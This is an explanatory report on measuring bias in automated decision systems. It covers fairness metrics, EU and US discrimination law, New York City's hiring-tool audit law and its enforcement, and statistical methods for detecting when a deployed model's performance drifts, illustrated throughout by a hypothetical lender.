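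Bell and colleagues also tested real data, including student exams, loans and diabetes risk. For 30,000 loan customers in Taiwan, default rates for men and women differed by 3.3 points, and groups of any size could pass all three tests. For a German exam in Ukraine, where rural and urban students differed by 18.4 points, no group could pass all three. These experiments show only that passing all three tests can be possible, because the program selected people using their true outcomes, which a lender doesn't know when it decides. Bell and colleagues argue that if a suitable group exists, so does a model that selects it, but that model might be only a list of names.

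*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) changes the problem by letting people respond to the decision rule, and shows that error rate balance and predictive parity can then both hold. For example, loan terms may affect how many borrowers repay, so the lender's base rates need not be fixed. The paper also cites earlier work that reconciled calibrated scores with equal error rates in the final decisions. That work doesn't contradict Chouldechova, because even with calibrated scores, approved applicants in two groups can repay at different rates.

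Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of tests and still fail another, even when the base rates are equal. Adding well-chosen tests reduces the worst remaining difference but never removes it. However, their definition of a test includes almost any average that could differ between groups, and some of those differences may matter to nobody. The theorem is a good reason not to certify a model as "fair" without qualification, but a law can still prohibit particular disparities.

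### Small, combined and unknown groups

Even a well-chosen measure is uncertain when groups are small. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the lender's impact ratio runs from about 0.71 to just under 0.80. If group B had only 50 applicants, it would run from 0.60 to 0.94. The lender would then pass the four-fifths rule by chance in about one year in three, even though its underlying approval rates were still 80% and 60%. With ten applicants in group B, a lender equally likely to approve people from either group would fail about 12% of the time.

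A model can also approve broad groups at the same rate while approving combinations of them at very different rates. Suppose each of the lender's groups contains 500 men and 500 women, and a new model approves 90% of the men and 50% of the women in group A, and 50% of the men and 90% of the women in group B. The approval rate is 70% for each group and for each sex, so both impact ratios are 1. Within group A, however, the impact ratio for women compared with men is 0.56.

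*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) explains that Kearns and colleagues called this problem fairness gerrymandering. Testing every combination soon leaves too few people in each group. Seven characteristics with two values each make 128 combinations, so the lender would have fewer than 16 applicants in each on average. Kearns and colleagues give small groups less weight for this reason, so their method is least sensitive to harm in the smallest groups. Bell and colleagues add that base rates usually differ more between combined groups, which makes it harder to pass several tests at once.

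Many decisions also have more than two outcomes. A lender could approve 70% of each group but offer group B mostly expensive loans, and a test of approval rates would miss the difference. The usual remedy is to test each outcome against all the others combined, but Grazioso and colleagues show that this can hide differences among the combined outcomes. They propose measures that compare every outcome directly.

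All these tests require the lender to know each person's group. When it has no record, it may infer race or sex from information such as names and addresses, and its mistakes will affect the result. Suppose it mislabels 20% of each group, and these mistakes are unrelated to whether it approved the person. The 1,000 people it labels as group A would include 800 from A and 200 from B, so their approval rate would be 76%. The rate for those it labels as group B would be 64%. The impact ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.84, and the lender would pass with the same decisions.

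Mistakes related to approval could also exaggerate the gap, for example if the method mislabelled mostly the wealthier members of group B. A regulator that accepts inferred data should therefore ask for the method's error rate, preferably measured on a sample of people whose group is known.

The United States is losing one source of recorded data. The Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026) reports that the EEOC voted on 8 December 2026 to stop collecting figures on the demographic make-up of companies' staff, which a 60-year-old rule had required tens of thousands of employers to supply. Workforce figures can't show how an employer treated its applicants, but without them it will be harder to spot companies that deserve a closer look. Missing data also weakened New York City's compulsory audits of hiring tools.

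### When a disparity is discrimination

Under EU law, a neutral rule is indirectly discriminatory if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Grazioso and colleagues explain that a statistical disparity alone doesn't prove indirect discrimination, but it can be enough to shift the burden of proof to the company. The law also covers disadvantages that a rule would cause, so a company or regulator can look for them before anyone has been harmed.

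US employment law has traditionally used three steps, as Knappenberger describes. The person suing must first show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The employer can then show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. If it does, the person suing can win only by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The Justice Department wants to make the second step much easier, so that an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful.

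A company can often make a disparity disappear by comparing similar people. Suppose the lender approved exactly those applicants whose income was above a certain line, 800 from group A and 600 from group B. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 100% above the line and zero below it. Treating this as a full explanation of the gap assumes that income is a fair reason to treat people differently. If income predicted repayment poorly, the comparison would hide the rule that caused the gap. Grazioso and colleagues note that choosing such control variables is itself a value judgment, and that a variable which stands in for a protected characteristic can mask a disparity.

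People can accept a bias test's figures and still disagree about what they mean, as happened with Facebook's job adverts. The campaign group Global Witness found that in France, Facebook showed adverts for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and adverts for mechanics to women 6% of the time (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*). The advertisers hadn't targeted either sex. France's equalities regulator ruled in October 2025 that the way Facebook showed the adverts was discriminatory. Facebook's owner, Meta, rejected the ruling and said its algorithms aim to reach the people most interested in each advert.

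Equal rates don't rule out discrimination either. The lender could raise its impact ratio to 1 by approving 800 people from group B at random. It would then refuse 120 of the group's reliable borrowers, twice as many as now, and give 320 loans to people who would default. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study of hiring in which researchers adjusted the data to equalise base rates. Traditional measures then suggested parity, but data from an audit study, which typically compares how matched applicants are treated, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

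Separate companies can also undermine each other's tests. An employer may buy one tool to sort CVs and another to score interviews, each tuned to a different definition of fairness. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) warns that the combined system may then meet no coherent standard of fairness, and recommends testing that system as a whole.

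### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If another model predicts repayment equally well with a smaller gap, the case for keeping the current one is weak. A lender can search for such a model by training many versions with different inputs and settings and recording the accuracy and impact ratio of each. It can then discard those that predict repayment too poorly and choose the remaining model with the smallest gap. In FinRegLab's study, such searches narrowed gaps better than dropping inputs did.

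Suppose the search finds a model that approves 780 people from group A, of whom 710 repay, and 640 from group B, of whom 560 repay. The impact ratio rises to 0.82. The lender makes ten more loans that borrowers repay and ten more that they don't. Since a default usually costs more than a good loan earns, the lender could argue that the new model performs slightly worse. The Justice Department's opinion would require an alternative to be "equally effective", and on a strict reading this model would not qualify. A law that relies on such searches therefore has to specify how much performance a company must give up.

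Searches can also produce false successes. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance can easily move the impact ratio by two or three hundredths, so the best of 100 models may look best only by chance. The lender should check the chosen model on applicants it didn't use in the search. A failed search doesn't prove that no better model exists, since the lender may have tried too few versions or left out useful data. A search also can't remove differences in base rates, so if the lender requires equal TPR and PPV, every model it finds will have an impact ratio of 0.75.

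The search uses data on race or sex to choose a model, even if that data is not an input to the model. The Justice Department's complaint about pressure towards race-based decisions could extend to this practice. EU law is more permissive, because Article 4a conditionally allows companies to use sensitive data to correct bias.

### The draft European standard

The draft standard prEN 18283, which opened for public comment in October 2026, sets out a procedure for choosing measures of bias. Like the EU AI Act, it doesn't prescribe a single measure. Under the main requirements, as Napolitano describes them, a provider must first identify the groups at risk, starting with the characteristics listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, then choose and justify a metric for each risk and set its error tolerances before testing. The provider records these choices in a "bias profile", part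 of the system's technical documentation. The draft also states that the measures can't all be optimised at once.

Under this procedure, the lender might identify a risk that its model refuses reliable borrowers in group B more often than those in group A. It could choose the TPR as its metric, explain why, and set a tolerance of three percentage points. The model would pass, because its TPR is 90% in both groups. If the lender had instead identified a risk that group B gets too few loans, it would probably have chosen the selection rate, and the 20-point gap in that rate would have been much harder to defend.

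Fixing the tolerance first stops a company from running the official test and then adjusting the pass mark to fit the result. It does less to stop a company that already knows how its model performs. The lender could work out all four measures informally, see that two are equal, and include only those two in its bias profile. An inspector would have to ask why the profile left out the others.

The draft makes the provider responsible for showing that a system is acceptable. Providers must test the data and the system's output, but the draft only recommends testing real-world outcomes. The lender could therefore check approval rates without ever finding out whether a similar share of approved borrowers repaid in each group. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's page on the draft, describes its scope as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer"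 according to their own specification. That wording seems to give companies considerable say over what counts as a problem, although they would still have to comply with discrimination law.

### Should providers choose the metric?

The best argument for letting providers choose is that no single metric suits every use. Grazioso and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where equal rates of predicted illness for men and women make little sense if the disease is more common in one sex. Error rates and predictive values are usually more relevant there. If the AI Act had required equal selection rates everywhere, it would have forced some hospitals to use worse tests. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that EU product laws generally state essential requirements and leave technical details to standards, so that the law doesn't become outdated as technology changes.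 A European technical report, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), already lists several rival fairness metrics.

But choosing a fairness metric is partly a political decision. A lender that chooses predictive parity puts its own exposure to defaults ahead of group B's access to credit, and people in group B have no say in the choice. Standards bodies may not be the right institutions to make that choice for everyone either. *Standardised bias?* questions whether technical standards can feasibly and legitimately settle such matters, and whether they are suited to protecting fundamental rights. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to ensure that the EU's AI standards are developed more openly (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

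Secrecy makes the problem worse, because only the provider and the authorities will see the bias profile. A rejected applicant won't know which measure the lender chose or how large a gap it considered acceptable. Napolitano points out that most high-risk systems will also reach the market without an external audit. National equality bodies may be able to help, and Equinet's guide for them, *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), covers the technical documentation, but they still need a reason to look at a particular lender. In the Facebook case, a campaign group could collect evidence by placing adverts, but people outside a lender can't easily see whom it refuses.

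Teodorescu and colleagues propose a public platform where companies would display their chosen fairness metrics, explain each one, and flag whether anyone had audited the results. Companies could still choose their metrics, but others could criticise the choice. A lender could still display only the metrics on which it did well, so it would be better to require the underlying counts. If the lender published how many people in each group applied, how many it approved and how many of those repaid, anyone could calculate the impact ratio and check predictive parity. The lender could still argue that predictive parity matters more, but the public would be able to see that its impact ratio was 0.75.

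## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring tools to publish how many people from each group applied and what share of them the tool favoured. Few employers have published anything. Those that did often did not know the sex or ethnicity of many applicants, and some tested their tools on invented data. The city enforced the law weakly, but several of the problems come from the law's design and would remain even if every employer obeyed it.

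### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. It applies only if employers use the software's output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, read that phrase narrowly in its 2023 rules. Under those rules, the law applies only if an employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way. An employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight would therefore usually fall outside the law.

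An independent auditor must have tested a covered tool within the past year. The auditor calculates the selection rate and the impact ratio for each sex, each of seven ethnic categories and each of the 14 combinations of sex and ethnic category. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

The employer must publish these figures on its website before it uses the tool, along with the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice and explain how to request a different selection process, although it doesn't have to offer one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

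The law sets no pass mark. DCWP's rules give an example of a valid audit, in which an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. Local Law 144 would allow the employer to keep using the tool once it had published that figure and notified candidates. Other discrimination laws would still apply, but DCWP doesn't enforce them.

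### Why so few employers published audits

About five months after enforcement began, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look for the audits and notices of 391 employers (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law by publishing no audit. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have decided that the law didn't apply to the way they used theirs. Two employers could use the same model and have different duties because one gives its score more weight. But some may have commissioned an audit and kept it off their website because they disliked the result. An outsider can't distinguish these cases, so researchers can't calculate how many of the 373 are violating the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

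Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. As in lending, a bad result could help a plaintiff, and no federal guidance protects employers that publish one. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for ignoring Local Law 144 at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that discrimination cases can cost much more. They suggest that employers' discretion may explain why nearly all the published impact ratios were above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. If employers with bad results kept them private, the published audits would make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

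### What the published audits contained

The most detailed study of the audits is *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025). They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications, although the law does not apply to all such software.

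At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, because an audit in the city's format contains 23 ratios. If each had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of audits would include at least one low ratio. A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence against a tool, especially if the group is small. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results that included a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate less than four-fifths of a White group's, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

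Some auditors also seem not to have calculated the ratio as the rules require. The most selected group should have a ratio of 1 and every other group a lower one, but 54% of audits included a ratio above 1. This mostly happened because the auditor had excluded some groups when choosing the group to compare the others with. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 42%, the third group's ratio should be 0.70, but it becomes 0.84 if the auditor ignores the first group because it is small.

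Most reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used test data, and Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the source of the data in another 9%. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favour no group on average, so with enough invented applicants this method would give almost any tool a ratio close to 1. Another audit used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. The rules allow test data when an employer has too few real records for a statistically significant audit. The employer must explain how it obtained the data, but doesn't have to show that the data resemble its applicants.

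Real records can mislead too, because the rules let auditors combine data from several employers. Suppose one employer has 900 male and 900 female applicants and selects half of each. Another has 100 of each and selects 50 men but only 20 women. The second employer's impact ratio is 0.4, but the combined ratio is 0.94, and both employers could publish the combined figure.

Gerchick and colleagues found what appeared to be the same results in reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. All four companies used tools from the vendor HireVue and audits by DCI Consulting Group. Shared data could explain the matches, and sharing it would be legal, but someone applying to JetBlue couldn't tell how much of the audit was about JetBlue.

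Many reports also left out information needed to interpret them. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the type of job in 62% of audits, or the date the employer first used the tool in 86%, even though the law requires that date. They found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the tool. Others replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, which makes it harder to see whether anything has changed.

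Some companies nevertheless made confident claims about their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version didn't seem to include the number of applicants in each group. An auditing firm declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of the people the tools had assessed. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool on any criterion.

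### How much could the missing data hide?

In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was missing, and in several, it was missing for more than half of the applicants. The law requires auditors to leave these people out of the calculation and report how many there are. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the results could change if they were included.

Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the impact ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, it would have selected 45 of 150 women, or 30%. Dividing by the men's 50% gives a ratio of 0.6. If the tool selected all 50, the women's rate would be 95 of 150, or about 63%, and the ratio would be about 1.27. In general, if a group has n known applicants, s of whom the tool selected, and x people have missing information, the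 bounds are:

s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

The employer could fail the four-fifths rule at either end of this range. At the upper end, women have the highest selection rate, so the men's ratio is 50% divided by 63%, or about 0.79. The published figure of 0.9 is therefore compatible with a disadvantage to women, a disadvantage to men or no disadvantage to either.

On this assumption, 70% of the reported ratios could fall below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. In the example, 25 of the 50 would then be women, and the ratio could still be as low as 0.72. These percentages show how often the published figures can't rule out a low ratio, not how often the tools produced one.

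Missing data affects the ratios of small groups most, as one of DCWP's illustrations shows. It describes an audit of about 2,600 people, with another 250 whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. The women's ratio is 0.98 and couldn't fall below 0.81 even if all 250 were women the tool had rejected. But only 41 applicants are Native American or Alaska Native, and if all 250 belonged to that group, its ratio could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.78. The rules also let auditors omit the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, including this one.

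An auditor could make the results more informative by reporting how many of the unidentified applicants the tool selected, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. But that number wouldn't be enough to determine the ratio. If the tool selected 24 of the 50, the ratio would be 0.92 if all 50 were women, but about 0.6 if the 24 were men and the 26 it rejected were women. The employer would need to persuade more applicants to state their sex, or estimate it and accept some errors.

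### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received two about hiring tools in that time (Hoodline, 2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

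DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. DCWP hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The true number of violations could be much larger, because neither review could measure how many employers should have published an audit and didn't. Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers known to have published audits, and all 32 companies came from those lists.

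DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, since a rejected applicant may not know that a tool scored her, let alone whether the law covers it. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff identified.

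Sources disagree about whether Local Law 144 lets DCWP act without first receiving a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed. The law's text doesn't limit the city to acting on complaints, and DCWP's review of 32 companies suggests that it could at least read published audits without waiting for a complaint.

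The city has since given DCWP more staff, a larger budget and a new research and analytics division. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner in early 2026. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive and technically sophisticated investigations and advises employers to list their automated hiring tools. In the autumn, Levine set out a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. It isn't clear that any of this has yet led to a penalty under Local Law 144.

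City legislators have also responded. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, and a separate bill would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement.

### Would stricter enforcement be enough?

If DCWP investigated every employer and fined each violation, covered employers would have to publish their audits, renew them every year and state when they first used the tool. Auditors would have to calculate impact ratios the same way. The audits would be easier to find and compare, but an employer could still avoid publishing anything by giving the tool's score slightly less weight.

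The narrow scope is partly the result of industry lobbying, according to earlier research that Gerchick and colleagues cite. A reasonable concern behind it is that some employers may return to methods that nobody audits if only automated tools need audits. One person who commented on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) argued that traditional hiring is worse, because a recruiter may reject a CV after ten seconds and leave no record of the reason. These are good reasons to check human decisions too, but they don't justify exempting a tool because the employer gives its score the same weight as an interview.

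Enforcement also can't fix a measure that doesn't reflect how employers use the scores. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit would report an impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's. Holistic AI, a firm that conducts these audits, warned DCWP in January 2023 that certain patterns of scores could make the median test misleading. Gerchick and colleagues recommend comparing groups across the whole range of scores and reporting the cut-offs employers use.

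The notices have a similar weakness. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, told DCWP that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year and that waiting ten business days to process them would prolong staff shortages. The final rules let an employer post a single notice on its careers page ten business days before it starts using the tool, which avoids a new delay for each applicant. The concession was sensible, but candidates have to find the notice, and the employer can refuse if they ask for a different process. Wright and colleagues add that candidates have no information about bias among human reviewers, so they can't tell whether a different process would treat them better.

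A pass mark would give the audits more force, but adding one to the present law could make the data worse. If every ratio had to reach 0.8, more than half of the published audits would fail, some of them by chance. Employers would have more reason to use random test data, combine their records with other companies' or treat their tools as outside the law. The city would do better to fix the data first, for example by requiring each employer to report its own applicants separately and register its audit with DCWP before using the tool. Gerchick and colleagues propose such a register, along with a public archive that would stop employers from overwriting old results.

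The city may soon have to amend the law. Local Law 144 takes its sex and ethnicity categories from a workforce report that the EEOC has voted to stop collecting. Unless the city writes its own list of categories, employers could argue that the law no longer specifies which groups an audit must compare.

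## Can monitoring detect that a system has stopped working well?

Monitoring can detect a decline in performance if the system handles many cases and their outcomes arrive quickly. The hypothetical lender has neither advantage. It waits about a year to learn whether a borrower has defaulted, it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, and it may need years to tell a modest rise in defaults from bad luck. Checks that don't need outcomes give faster results, but they can miss the most serious kind of change.

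### How a model goes out of date

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in the relation between those data and the outcome. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) distinguishes three types. In the table, X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome.

| Type | What changes | Example at the lender | Visible without outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
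| Covariate drift | The mix of cases, P(X) | More applicants have low incomes | Yes |
| Prior probability shift | The base rate, P(Y) | Fewer applicants would repay | Partly |
| Concept drift | The relation between input and outcome, P(Y given X) | Applicants look the same on paper, but higher rents make them likelier to default | No |

The types overlap, because a base rate can't change unless the mix of cases or the relation changes too.

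Drift doesn't always reduce performance. If the lender's model predicts equally well at every income, an increase in low-income applicants will lower its approval rate but not its accuracy. It's also hard to guess which changes will do harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones. Moving the digits sideways looks milder to a person than blurring them or drawing a zigzag across them, but of these distortions, only the sideways move consistently and seriously reduced the network's accuracy.

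### Comparing new applicants with old ones

The quickest check compares this year's applicants with those in the data used to build the model. Lenders most often use the population stability index (PSI), according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The lender sorts applicants into groups, for example by income, and calculates:

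PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of applicants in group j when the lender built the model, and Pⱼ is the share now. A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change and anything higher as a substantial one.

Suppose the share of applicants with low incomes rises from 10% to 20%. The population stability index (PSI) is 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.1) + (−0.1) × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.08. By the rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates little change, even though the share has doubled.

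The thresholds are also the same regardless of the number of applicants. If the lender sorted scores into ten equal bands and checked only 100 applicants, chance would push the PSI above 0.1 more than a third of the time, even if nothing had changed. With 2,000 applicants, a PSI of 0.02 would be good evidence of a real change. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) argues that fixed thresholds lead lenders to rebuild models too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are large. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* concludes that the index has "little statistical merit".

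One remedy is to test whether a PSI is larger than chance would produce, and *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives the standard errors for this. But with enough data, such tests can detect changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100,000 clients, of whom 50.5% are men instead of the expected 50%. A standard test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, with a p-value of 0.15%. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest also reporting how much the old and new distributions overlap, which is 90% in the lender's income example. The overlap is easier to explain to a manager, but the manager must still decide how much is enough.

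The index can raise an alarm when nobody's risk has changed. In another example, a scorecard counts recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new credit provider enters the market and checks everybody's records for marketing, so every applicant looks riskier.

The most serious limitation of monitoring without outcomes is that it can't detect concept drift, a change in the relation between a system's inputs and the outcome it predicts. Solozobov added artificial drift to a dataset of about 590,000 transactions and monitored it with a combination of signals that didn't require outcomes. The signals detected the drift every time the mix of transactions changed, but not when only the relation between a transaction's features and fraud changed. Fraudsters have good reason to cause concept drift by making their purchases look ordinary.

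*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) had less success even when monitoring inputs. It simulated drift in a mental health model and compared the distributions of 22 inputs at each step. Occasional alerts appeared before performance had declined, and they were unrelated to the size of the drift.

### Counting defaults

The direct method is to wait for outcomes and count the errors. The lender's model has a default rate of 10% among approved borrowers in each group. Suppose the rate in group B rises to 12%. The number of completed loans the lender needs to detect this is:

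n = [ (z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

The old default rate, p₀, is 0.10 and the new one, p₁, is 0.12. If the lender accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.842. The lender then needs data on about 1,470 loans. It would expect 147 defaults among them at the old rate and 176 at the new one, so detecting the rise depends on 29 extra defaults.

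The lender issues 600 loans a year to Group B, so issuing that many would take about two and a half years. The lender must then wait for the last of them to mature. Du Pisanie and colleagues write that banks usually define a default as three missed payments within 12 months, so the wait would add another year. The lender would therefore need almost three and a half years from the start of the rise to detect it, and would still have a one in five chance of missing it.

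Article 72 of the EU AI Act and the US bank regulators' SR 26-2 leave such choices to the company, so a lender could run a separate 5% test on each year's 600 loans. Each test would have only about an even chance of detecting this rise.

Larger changes are much easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 250 loans, which group B supplies in five months. A bank that made 60,000 such loans a year would issue the 1,470 loans in nine days, but it would have to wait just as long for them to mature.

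Monitoring the combined default rate would be slower than monitoring group B alone, even though it would draw on all 1,400 loans the lender makes each year. If only group B's default rate rises to 12%, the combined rate rises to just under 10.9%. The lender would need about 7,800 loans, or five and a half years' worth, to detect that increase.

### Checking repeatedly without more false alarms

The calculation above assumes that the lender tests once, after the 1,470th loan. In practice it would want to look earlier. If it divided the loans into ten equal batches and, after each batch, ran an ordinary 5% test on all the results so far, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 17%. Dividing the 5% among the ten tests would correct for this, but Podkopaev and Ramdas show that it makes real problems harder to detect, because it ignores the fact that each test after the first reuses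 all the earlier loans.

They propose a sequential test instead, which works like this:

1. Before release, use a test sample to calculate an upper limit for the model's normal error rate.
2. Choose a tolerance, meaning how much worse the model may become before someone should act.
3. As outcomes arrive, calculate a lower limit for the average error rate since release.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

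The method sets the lower limit cautiously enough to hold at every check, however many the lender makes. As long as the average error rate stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, or whatever figure the lender picks, even if the mix of applicants keeps changing. The guarantee assumes that cases are independent, which is doubtful if, for example, a factory closure causes many borrowers to default together.

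The protection against false alarms makes the test slower to detect real problems. If the upper limit were 11% and the tolerance one percentage point, the lower limit would have to exceed 12% to trigger the alarm. The rise in group B would probably never do so. Averaging results since release also makes a recent decline in performance look smaller. After three years at 10% and one at 12%, with the same number of loans each year, the average default rate is 10.5%.

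### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods try to avoid the wait by estimating a model's accuracy from new inputs alone. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses the model's confidence in each prediction. If a model was right in 90% of test cases, the method finds the level of confidence that 90% of those cases exceeded. If 85% of new cases exceed that level, the method estimates that accuracy has fallen to 85%. On standard collections of images and text, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

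Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work for every kind of change. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 borrowers the lender approved in the past had low incomes. Of these, 40 defaulted, as did 60 of the other 800, so the overall default rate was 10%. Among this year's borrowers, 220 of every 1,000 have low incomes, and nobody knows yet who will default. There are at least two possible explanations:

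- More people with low incomes have applied, but borrowers at each income level are as likely to default as before. The default rate will be 10.25%.
- More people who will default have applied. Low-income borrowers still make up 40% of those who default and about 18% of those who repay, as they did in the past. The only default rate that fits the new figure of 220 is 19%.

The lender's data are identical in both cases, so a method that gives the right answer under one explanation must give the wrong answer under the other. More applications wouldn't help, because they would fit both explanations equally well. Garg and colleagues show that one can work out the accuracy of any given model only if the assumptions about the change allow only one relation between inputs and outcomes. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best model for the new conditions.

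One widely used open-source method, from NannyML, assumes that the model's probabilities are still correct. If the lender's model gives approved borrowers an average default risk of 10%, the method estimates a default rate of 10%, even if rising rents have pushed the true rate to 15%. Solozobov notes that this method typically overestimates performance after concept drift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Amoukou and colleagues that trains a second model to estimate the first one's errors. This can help separate harmful changes from harmless ones, but the second model also learned from past cases, so Garg and colleagues' result applies to it.

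### Combining a few outcomes with many estimates

A few true outcomes can remove the need for such assumptions. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to guess the outcomes of many cases, then correct the resulting estimate with the few outcomes they know. Suppose the guesses put the main model's error rate at 9% across 1,000 new cases. For another 100 cases with known outcomes, the guesses put it at 8%, but the true rate is 11%. The guessed rate is three percentage points too low for those 100 cases, so the corrected estimate for the new cases is 12%. Bad guesses make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

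The researchers combined this estimate with a sequential test and tried it on images that became gradually noisier. At each step, the monitor received one image with its true label and 15 without. The average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a test that used only the true labels, so the guesses brought a modest gain. A method without any true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. The settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many companies would find too high, and a stricter limit would have delayed the alarms.

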